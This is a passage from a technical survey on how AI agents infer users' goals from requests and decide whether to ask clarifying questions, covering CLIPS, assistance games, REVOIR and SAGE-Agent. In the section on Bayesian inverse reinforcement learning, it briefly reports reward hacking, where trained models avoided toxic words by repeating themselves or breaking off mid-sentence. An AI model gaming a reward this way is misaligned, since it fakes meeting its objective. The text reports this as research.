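At *H* = 1, only the current decision counts, and instructions work best. At longer horizons, descriptions work better because they carry over to new situations. The listener can therefore also learn from which form the speaker chooses. A speaker who gives an instruction is probably thinking about the present case, so the listener should be careful about generalising from it.

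To test this, the researchers asked people to advise tourists on picking mushrooms whose value depended on colour and pattern. The 99 participants kept in the analysis chose 2,772 pieces of advice from menus, and all but three used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when there were more patches to come. A literal listener who followed this advice earned an average of 0.79 per later choice. A pragmatic listener who knew the horizon (how many patches the tourist would visit) earned 0.93, and one who had to infer it earned 0.94. The gain came mainly from instructions, which teach a literal listener little beyond what to do now. Using the inferences as a starting point also helped when the listeners went on to learn by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without advice fell short of the best possible total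 by 12.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the literal listener and 9.4 to 9.8 for the pragmatic ones.

The menus made the experiment much simpler than interpreting real requests, because every utterance had a known meaning. An agent that reads free text needs another way to get a likelihood.

### Combining words with actions

Users also reveal their goals through what they do. Suppose the agent on the shared drive has seen the user copy a 2019 project to a backup disk. Suppose also that 60% of users who want an archive would do that, compared with 5% of other users, and that the action is independent of the wording once the goal is fixed. The probability of "archive old projects" then rises from 0.40 to 0.89.

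Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that does this over many steps. It models the user as someone who has a goal *g*, works out a joint plan π for both parties, carries out the user's part, and now and then mentions a few important steps of the plan. A language model then estimates how likely the user would be to express those steps in the words observed. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, the update is

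$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi)\,\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(a^{h}_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where *u*ₜ is what the user says at step *t* (possibly nothing), *a*ʰₜ is what the user does, and *s*ₜ is the state of the environment. The assistant's own actions are deliberately absent. If an assistant that had not yet moved took its own stillness as part of the user's plan, it would conclude that the user had a goal that needed no help.

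CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the remaining goals. In one puzzle, the user asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both gems the user might want, so CLIPS unlocks it without determining which gem the user wants. In another, the user asks for one red key but needs two to reach the likely goal, so CLIPS fetches both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, and on 25 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the user's true goal. That probability cannot always reach 1, because some puzzles leave several goals equally plausible.

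| Method | Doors, keys and gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Same model, words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Same model, actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | – |

The rows for words only and actions only are the most informative because they show how much each source of evidence adds to the other. The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date, and that model saw only the final frame of each puzzle. CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated closely (0.93) with the average judgement of 100 human participants.

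Much of this is due to the system's setting. The researchers described each environment in a formal planning language and gave CLIPS a complete list of possible goals, which it checked one by one. They acknowledge that this approach stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, even when its posterior is nearly flat.

### Assistance games

In CLIPS, the user and the assistant work towards one goal that only the user knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general definition of this situation, which researchers now call an assistance game. It consists of:

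- a set of states *S*, and a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a rule *T* for how the state changes after both have acted
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that pays both players the same amount
- a starting distribution *P*₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

Only the human sees θ at the start. Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though teaching and learning are not part of the definition.

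The paper's example shows why teaching can differ from doing the task well. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own items, and the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward by assuming that people do the task well, would misread this human.

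Games in which two players know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about what the other may have seen. Here the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state. In the reduced problem, the decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ. The hidden state is the pair (*s*, θ), so a drive with 1,000 states and an instruction with three readings give 3,000 hidden states. The robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ.

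The result describes the best that two perfectly coordinated players could do, but finding that solution still takes a lot of computation. If the human has ten possible actions, there are 10³ possible rules for choosing an action under each of three readings, and 10²⁰ for twenty readings. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and the requirement that the human be rational. A simpler approach is to fix a model of how the user behaves, which leaves the assistant with an ordinary POMDP. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used this approach for CLIPS, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses it for language-model agents whose hypotheses about the user are sentences.

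### Open-universe assistance games

An assistance game needs the set Θ before it begins, but people often form their goals while talking to an agent. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" only after the agent asks a question. The paper's open-universe assistance game replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change at each turn of the conversation. The reward is the number of active goals the agent has satisfied.

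Exact inference is impossible here, so the researchers approximate it with a method called GOOD, which uses language models for every step. After each round of dialogue, the models propose new sets of goals, including goals the user has only implied. They then remove sets that no longer fit and rank the rest. The likely sets go to the part of the agent that acts, along with the unlikely ones as possible topics for conversation.

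In the simpler version of the ranking, a language model picks the most likely set of goals. In the other, it compares the sets in pairs. A win adds two points to a set's win score α, and a loss adds two to its loss score β. A tie adds a smaller amount to both sets' α if both seem likely, or to both sets' β if neither does. GOOD models each set's true win rate as a Beta distribution with mean α/(α + β), so a set with α = 6 and β = 2 has a mean of 0.75. It keeps a set if the mean is high enough and the variance low enough.

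That 0.75 is a win rate, not a posterior probability. The win rates of competing sets do not add up to 1, and the calculation does not use the likelihood of the user's words. An agent that multiplied these win rates by rewards would be wrongly treating them as probabilities. However, the pairwise method ranked candidates well in a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, where the candidates were four rephrasings of each of five answers. It put a correct candidate first every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer or for a distribution worked 56–63% of the time.

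In the main experiments, the agents helped simulated users with grocery shopping, a household robot and two kinds of coding task. Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with agents that had the full conversation or a summary of it, but no explicit list of goals. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat these baselines on the quality of the final result, though it cost modestly more per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and coding tasks than for grocery shopping, which has more acceptable outcomes. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but that measure penalised any system that did not display its reasoning about goals, so the baselines had little chance of scoring well.

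The "at least one version" standard is lenient because the better version can differ between domains. Language models did the scoring, and a small check with human raters supported their scores, with correlations of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for robot actions.

### Why one reward rarely emerges

Even with a complete list of hypotheses and plenty of evidence, an agent may be unable to tell some rewards apart, a problem called non-identifiability. This is harmless when the rewards differ only by a doubling or an added constant, because the best action stays the same. It matters when rewards agree on everything seen so far but disagree later. Suppose that in every comparison the preferred reply was both shorter and more polite by the same amount. A reward for brevity, a reward for politeness and any mixture of the two then explain the choices equally well, but they score a long, polite reply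 differently. More data of the same kind will not show which reward is right.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning deals with the problem by keeping a posterior over reward functions instead of picking one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used it to infer what a language model had been trained to do. They first trained small models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then set the classifier aside and tried to recover the reward from pairs of continuations, one from the trained model (*o*⁺) and one from the original (*o*⁻). The reward was a weighted sum of text features φ with unknown weights θ. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero, and the likelihood was a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed scale *a*:

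$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(a\,\theta^\top[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The researchers split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 when they fitted the reward in a single step and −897 after the sequential updates, although the two rewards predicted the preferences about equally well. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that little ambiguity remains.

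The difference mattered once the researchers trained new models on the inferred rewards. Training on the average reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off mid-sentence. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. However, the first-round reward was based on a fifth of the data, so it may have failed simply because it had too little. A narrow posterior can also be wrong, because it will shrink around a wrong answer if the features cannot express the right one. Developers often approximate such a posterior with an ensemble of reward models, which takes less computation.

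Language can help when behaviour is ambiguous. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. One curved demonstration could mean "stay away from the laptop", "stay close to the person" or simply "move in curves". The words "stay away" are just as ambiguous alone, but together with the path they often identify a single preference. A language model receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and infers what would explain the detour.

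A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, setting *m*ⱼ to 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one. Training adds a penalty whenever the reward changes after random noise in an irrelevant number:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1 - m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\big|$$

Here *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the state *s* with noise added to its *j*th number, and ℓ is the instruction. The penalty is less strict than deleting the numbers marked irrelevant, and deletion did badly when the language model marked the wrong ones. A baseline that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

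Resolving the ambiguous instructions was less reliable. The language model's clarified versions included the right one 76.4% of the time, in tests with only six simple preferences. Clarification raised the masks' precision (the share of marked numbers that mattered) from 0.53 to 0.71, but slightly lowered the share of relevant numbers they marked, from 0.91 to 0.88. The method also produces a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty, which Hwang and colleagues list as future work.

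### Where the inference goes wrong

A posterior can be precise and wrong, most obviously when the model of the user is wrong. If 40% of users who want temporary files cleared would say "free up space", rather than 20%, the posterior on the shared drive returns to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different reading becomes the most probable. Few developers have measured such percentages. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that one message is not enough to define the update, which depends on the human's entire assumed policy, including what they would have done with other goals.

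Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to treat a person who is simply doing a task as a teacher, or to treat a teacher as someone simply doing the task. They proved that the first mistake never gives a better result than the second in any game with a shared payoff. When a person is simply doing the task, a robot that expects teaching can do no better than one that expects ordinary behaviour. If the person then switches to teaching in a way suited to the robot that expects ordinary behaviour, that robot's result cannot get worse.

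They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with eight possible reward functions, some of whom knew that a learner would study their path. The robot that expected teaching inferred the reward less accurately when people were not teaching. Even when they were, it did slightly worse, though that difference was not statistically significant. This was partly because people vary, and the model of ordinary behaviour described 30% of the would-be teachers better. In the mushroom study, by contrast, every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, even those that assumed a fixed horizon. Pragmatic inference can therefore help, but finding out whether it does in a given setting requires data from real users.

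A model that better predicts what users say can be worse at inferring what they want. In an example from Milli and Dragan, users with goal A send message 1 twice and message 2 once, while users with goal B send message 2 twice and message 3 four times. One model treats message 2 as equally likely under both goals, and another treats it as twice as likely under goal B. The first model assigns the full set of messages four times the probability because it is more accurate about how often users with goal B send message 3. Under both models, message 1 identifies goal A and message 3 identifies goal B, so only message 2 is ambiguous. For the three times message 2 is sent, the second model assigns the true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first. Developers who choose a user model by how well it predicts text may therefore choose one that is worse at inferring goals.

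The true goal may also be missing from the list. If the user of the shared drive wants large videos moved to another disk, the three posteriors still add up to 1 and don't show that all three listed goals are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design also cannot work well unless some reward in its hypothesis space is close to the true one. Having a language model write the list helps only to the extent that the model generates the right entry. When Ma and colleagues repeated their ranking test with generated candidates, which were not guaranteed to include the right answer, the pairwise method's accuracy fell from 100% to 33%, about the same as that of the simpler methods.

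An agent can reserve some probability for "something else". If that entry has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.4, and the other priors are scaled down so that they all sum to 1, its posterior is 0.13. But the 0.4 is a guess about goals that nobody has described, and the agent has no reward to assign to them. The entry is more useful as a reason to ask an open question than as an input to a calculation.

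Finally, a language model's probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes surface form competition, in which several ways of writing the same answer split its probability, so a wrong answer with one common wording can get the highest probability. In multiple-choice tests, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that a model chose the right electric charge after "charge of -3" was reworded as "negative three charge". Longer readings also tend to score lower, because the probabilities of their words are multiplied together. If every word has a probability of 0.3, a three-word reading scores about eleven times as high as a five-word one, whatever the user meant.

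CLIPS scores the same utterance under each hypothesis, so the utterance's length cannot favour any of them. The wording of each hypothesis in the prompt can still change its score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also chose older models without chat training because those models' probabilities were more spread out, which suggests that the choice of model affects how confident the posterior looks. Averaging over several paraphrases of each goal would reduce the effect of any one wording, but it would not make the average match how often real users with that goal type "free up space". Developers can check that match only against requests whose purpose they know.

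## Deciding whether to ask or act

An agent with a posterior over rewards can act on it now or first ask the user a question. A question takes the user's time and attention, so the agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its action enough to justify the interruption. The agent can estimate this improvement from the posterior, the rewards and a model of how the user would answer.

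### The value of an answer

Write *b*(*R*) for the posterior probability that the user's reward function is *R*. An agent that acts now should choose the action with the highest expected reward, which is worth

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_R b(R)\,R(a)$$

Suppose the agent asks a question *q* instead. It will hear answer *y* with probability *P*(*y* | *q*), which averages over what users with each reward function would say, and Bayes' rule then turns *b* into an updated posterior *b*ᵧ. The value of information is the expected rise in the reward of the best action:

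$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent should ask a question *q* when VoI(*q*) is greater than the cost of asking, *c*(*q*), which means that the expected reward after the answer, minus that cost, is higher than the expected reward of acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language-model agents. Their agent looks for the question with the largest margin of value over cost, asks it if the margin is positive, and repeats the calculation after each answer. It acts once no question has a positive margin.

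The request "Free up space on the shared drive" left the agent with probabilities of 0.33 for clearing temporary files, 0.40 for archiving old projects and 0.27 for deleting them. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

| Action | User wants temporary files cleared | User wants projects archived | User wants projects deleted | Expected reward now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5.33 |
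| Archive old projects | −2 | 10 | 6 | 4.93 |
| Delete old projects | −50 | −50 | 10 | −34.00 |

Clearing temporary files helps a little whatever the user meant, so it is the best action for now, even though archiving is the most likely meaning.

Suppose the agent asks, "Do you mean only the temporary files?" and the user answers truthfully. The user says yes with probability 1/3, and the agent then clears the temporary files for a reward of 10. If the user says no, the probability of "archive" rises to 0.6 and that of "delete" to 0.4, so the agent archives for an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. The expected reward over both answers is 8.93, which is 3.60 more than acting now.

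The agent could instead ask, "Do you want the old projects archived?" The user says yes with probability 0.4, and the agent then earns 10. If the user says no, clearing temporary files is still the best action, with an expected reward of 6.89. The average is 8.13, a gain of only 2.80.

### Why information gain can pick the worse question

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in entropy. The table gives it in bits (base-2 logarithms).

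| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Only the temporary files? | 0.918 bits | 3.60 |
| Archive the old projects? | 0.971 bits | 2.80 |
| Delete the old projects? | 0.837 bits | 1.87 |
| Which of the three? | 1.566 bits | 4.67 |

Of the yes-or-no questions, the one about archiving has the highest information gain because its answer splits the probability most evenly, but the one about temporary files is worth more. If the user answers no to that question, the agent switches from clearing them to archiving, which scores well under both remaining readings. After a no to the archiving question, the agent would still clear temporary files, which earns only 3 if the user wanted the projects deleted.

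*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* relates the two measures by considering an agent that earns no reward for its actions, only ln *b*(*R*), where *b*(*R*) is the probability it gives to the true reading. For this agent, *V*(*b*) equals −*H*(*b*), so the value of a question is exactly its information gain. Maximising information gain is therefore the right policy for an agent whose only task is to know what the user wants.

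If asking does not itself reduce the reward, an answer cannot make a perfectly rational agent worse off on average, since the agent can always ignore it. The same paper proves this using the fact that the updated posteriors, averaged over the possible answers, equal the current posterior. The expected reward of any fixed action is linear in the posterior, so the expected reward of the best action is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Its average over the possible answers is then at least its value under the current posterior. The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are correct and that the same actions are available before and after the answer, but language-model agents often meet neither condition.

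A question is less valuable when the answers are unreliable. If users answered "Only the temporary files?" incorrectly 20% of the time, the value of asking it would fall from 3.60 to 2.08. An agent can also stop asking questions before it has resolved all its uncertainty. After a truthful "no", a second question that separates "archive" from "delete" would raise the expected reward by 1.6, from 8.4 to 10. The agent should ask it if an interruption reduces the reward by 1, and archive without asking if an interruption reduces it by 2.

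### Estimating the values with a language model

The example had three readings and a table of rewards. A real agent has to make up both as it goes. The method in *Rational Clarification*, called REVOIR, uses a language model for each part:

1. The model proposes hypotheses about what the user wants, written as sentences. It then scores each from 0 to 10 for consistency with the conversation, and REVOIR divides the scores by their total to get weights.
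2. The model drafts an action and scores how well it would serve a user with each goal. The weighted average, less any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, drafts a new action and scores it. The average score, less the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
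4. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and acts otherwise.

Five hypotheses and five questions require 25 simulated answers before each decision. The weights are also rough, because scores of 9 and 3 become 0.75 and 0.25 even though nothing establishes that a 9 is three times as probable as a 3. The researchers avoided the model's word probabilities because typos and text length affect them.

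They first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. One question is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the answer depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one meaning in mind and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The main baseline was ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting and decides when to ask. Other baselines used REVOIR's hypotheses but chose questions by information gain, or kept asking until entropy fell below a threshold.

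The results for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, show the trade-off most fully. In these tests, the agent could answer only once. REVOIR penalizes messages only when they exceed a set number of words, and the researchers varied that limit.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, highest word limit | 9.06 | 0.536 |
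| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| Model told the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR beat the information-gain version at every word limit and asked fewer questions. Its lead over ordinary prompting is much less clear. At an intermediate limit, REVOIR scored 0.544 with 3.95 questions, about the same as ReAct. Taking the best of 20 ReAct samples scored higher than any version of REVOIR but used more than three times as many tokens. But with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR answered more accurately than every ReAct variant. The information-gain and entropy versions came close only by asking more questions (1.3 to 2.8 times as many with GPT-5.4-mini).

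More reasoning did not make ReAct better at deciding when to ask. The researchers ran it with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" level it asked very few questions. Correctness improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

With some reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers beat every method that could ask questions, because the model listed the actors from several versions of the film and the scoring did not penalise length. For a factual question, covering every reading can be a reasonable alternative to asking. An agent can't do this with the shared drive, because it cannot both delete the projects and keep them.

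The second test, ADAPT, is closer to agent work. The agent prepares meals in a text-based kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Its score is the percentage of preferences it satisfies. All the methods in the table used Llama-3.1-70B, and the figures are for users whose preferences had not appeared in any training data or examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
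|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, a model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Asking two questions worked about as well as asking 22, but the ask-or-act rule is only part of the reason. These REVOIR figures come from a version that tracks a separate probability for each preference. When the hypotheses were complete sets of preferences, REVOIR without examples used the same rule but satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as ReAct. Separate probabilities treat preferences as independent, which is often wrong (someone who avoids milk may well avoid cheese), but it helped a great deal here.

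### When the user can correct the agent

Acting can also be a way of asking. If the user can see the result and object, a wrong action brings a correction, and REVOIR counts that information when it values acting:

$$V^{\text{act}} = \bar R(b,a) + p_{\text{cor}} \sum_n w_n\big(\bar R(b'_n, a'_n) - C_n\big)$$

Here *R̄*(*b*, *a*) is the expected reward of action *a*, and *p*_cor is the estimated chance of a correction. For each hypothesis *n*, with weight *w*ₙ, the sum includes the reward of a second attempt minus the penalty *C*ₙ for writing the correction. REVOIR saves computation by setting *p*_cor to 1 minus the largest weight. This estimate ignores which action the agent took, so a harmless first attempt and a terrible one get the same estimated chance of correction.

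Suppose that in the shared-drive example, a question or a correction reduces the reward by 1, and clearing temporary files does no harm. If the agent clears them at once, a third of users are satisfied and say nothing. The rest explain what they wanted, and the agent does it. The expected reward is ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 9 = 9.33. Asking "Which of the three?" reduces the reward by 1 for every user, leaving 9, so acting first is slightly better. This holds only because the first action is harmless. If the agent had deleted projects instead, a correction would not bring them back.

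On CondAmbigQA, REVOIR adjusted in roughly this way. With Llama-3.1-8B and the highest word limit, its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.57, all questions, to 3.85 (2.58 questions and 1.27 corrections) once the user could object. The information-gain version's total rose from 9.06 to 10.21. At the lowest word limit, REVOIR's total also rose, from 1.94 to 2.24.

The value of a correction depends on what information people include in it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play an operator who knows facts that a planning agent lacks, such as that a driver is finishing early. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would fix it. A language model playing the same role with a simple prompt left out the fact in only 7% of its replies. If users of the shared drive said only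 "No, that's not it", the agent would archive next, and acting first would be worth ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × (8.4 − 1) = 8.27, so asking would be better.

REVOIR's simulated users also judge answers differently from people. Nine people read transcripts from the test and agreed with the simulated user on whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But they rejected only eight of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so the simulation may produce more corrections than real users would bother to write. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user declined to answer 20% of its questions, with replies like "Just go with your best guess."

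### Uncertainty over tool calls

Many agents act by calling tools, which are functions with named parameters. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to simplify the problem. Its SAGE-Agent tracks probabilities over possible tool calls rather than over sentences about the user's goals.

In SAGE-Agent, a language model drafts candidate tool calls and marks any parameter it cannot fill in as unknown. A known parameter gets a certainty of 1, an unknown one with *n* allowed values gets 1/*n*, and an unknown one with unlimited values gets 0.0001. The call's certainty is the product of these values. Suppose a tool for moving files needs a source, one of four destination disks, and a choice of whether to compress. If the user has named only the source, the certainty of any complete call is 1 × ¼ × ½ = 0.125.

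A question divides the candidate calls into groups, one for each possible answer. SAGE-Agent adds up the probability π of the best call in each group and subtracts the probability of the best call overall:

$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q) = \sum_m \max_{c \in C_m} \pi_c - \max_c \pi_c$$

With eight equally likely calls, asking about the disk is worth 4 × 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.375, and asking about compression is worth 0.125. The agent asks about the disk first because there are more disks than compression settings to choose from, not because a wrong disk would do more harm.

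The EVPI formula measures the value of the answer to one particular question. Its name, "expected value of perfect information", is misleading because in decision theory that term means the value of learning everything relevant, which is 4.67 in the shared-drive example. The formula is the ordinary value of information with a reward of 1 for exactly the right call and 0 for any other. "Only the temporary files?" and "Archive the old projects?" therefore both score 0.33, because all mistakes count as equally bad.

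SAGE-Agent then subtracts a redundancy cost:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(q) = \lambda \sum_{a \in A(q)} n_a$$

*A*(*q*) is the set of parameters that the question covers, and *n*ₐ counts how often the agent has already asked about parameter *a*, so the first question about each parameter carries no penalty. The agent stops asking when one call is probable enough, when it reaches its question limit, or when the best question scores less than α times the probability of the best call. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and α to 0.1. With those settings, a repeat question must gain more than 0.5, so the agent will seldom follow up on a vague answer.

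Treating parameters as independent can also produce unnecessary questions. If users who choose the archive disk always want compression, an answer about the disk also settles whether to compress, but SAGE-Agent still gives compression a certainty of ½. A more serious error is failing to ask a necessary question. This happens if the language model fills in a parameter with a guess instead of marking it unknown, because SAGE-Agent then counts the guess as certain and has no reason to ask.

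Suri and colleagues tested the agent on their own benchmark, ClarifyBench, which covers documents, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and file systems. It has 241 clear requests, 213 ambiguous ones and 198 that would cause an error if the agent carried them out literally. To create many of the ambiguous requests, they hid up to three arguments of a successful tool call, had GPT-4o write five requests that omitted them, and asked a human annotator to choose the best. The table gives the percentage of tool calls with correct parameters when GPT-4o ran the agents.

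| Method | Ambiguous: correct | Questions | Clear: correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Active Task Disambiguation, based on entropy | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| ProCOT, prompted to anticipate ambiguity | 54.3% | 2.07 | 67.0% | 2.14 |
| ReAct with the tools' parameter rules | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

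The reduction in questions is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. SAGE-Agent beats the best baseline by 4 points on ambiguous requests, with a spread of more than 20 points around each average. Giving ReAct the parameter rules accounts for most of the improvement over plain ReAct. SAGE-Agent also asked roughly one question per clear request, though these should have needed none. In a smaller test, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18–27% and barely changed accuracy. Many of the repeat questions had therefore been useless.

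The same probabilities can also be used to train the agent. Suri and colleagues trained small models to choose between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering directly. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the probability of the best call, and the reward for a question by 1 minus that probability. A correct call therefore gets more reward when the agent is confident, and a question gets the most when the agent is unsure. On the When2Call benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 36.5% to 65.2% accuracy and a 7-billion-parameter model from 36.7% to 62.9%. The larger model reached only 45.1% with the unweighted reward. These are the best of three runs, so typical gains may be smaller.

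### Thresholds and self-reported uncertainty

A simpler agent asks whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. *InfoGatherer* (2026) combines such a threshold with information gain. Its agent asks the question it expects to reduce entropy most, stops asking once its probabilities are decisive enough, and declines to answer if it runs out of turns.

An agent that asks only when its uncertainty passes a threshold ignores the stakes. Suppose a question would raise the agent's chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.84, and asking reduces the reward by 0.05. The agent should ask if a right answer is worth 10, since the expected gain is 0.4, but not if it is worth 1, since the gain is only 0.04, even though the uncertainty is the same in both cases. Dong and colleagues tested this with two tasks, guessing an animal (worth 1) and diagnosing a disease (worth 10). In the diagnosis task, their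 agent kept questioning the patient for several rounds after the threshold-based agent had stopped.

Good thresholds also differ between models. The entropy-threshold baseline in REVOIR stops asking when certainty reaches a tuned level. Certainty is measured as 1 − *H*/*H*_max, which is 0 when all hypotheses are equally probable and 1 when one is certain. When the agent could answer only once, the best level was 0.25 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.85 for GPT-5.4-mini. On the shared drive, a no to "Only the temporary files?" leaves a certainty of 0.39, so an agent with a threshold of 0.25 would archive at that point, while one with a threshold of 0.85 would keep asking.

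Entropy can be a misleading measure of whether a request is ambiguous. *CLAIM* (2026) trained models on decisions about when to clarify, and found that labels based on entropy alone or on a language model's judgement alone were not reliable enough. The two signals caught different aspects of ambiguity.

Matsnev tried to separate the kinds of uncertainty by prompting. Before each step, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request is, and separately how confident it is in its next action. If the request's rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask. The method needs no training, repeated sampling or access to word probabilities, so it works with any commercial model.

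The tests used online shopping and household tasks, and half the tasks in each set had a detail removed. Matsnev scored five models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of clarification requests that were warranted) and recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked). Compared with a single confidence score, the separate ratings raised average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks. But an agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67. The method therefore scored lower than always asking would on shopping tasks, and about the same on household tasks. Always asking would annoy users who had given complete instructions, but F1 reflects this only weakly.

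The ratings were also unstable. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's recall on household tasks fell from 48% to 4%. Its confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Average success across the models fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the extra instructions distracted them from their tasks. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was complete and little about the action itself.

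### Asking about what matters

A missing fact can be important in general and still make no difference to the decision. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, in which a solver can calculate how much each missing fact matters. For a fact *h*, they look for the plan *x* whose worse result is best, given that *h* may or may not hold:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \text{without } h),\ \ell(x; \text{with } h)\}$$

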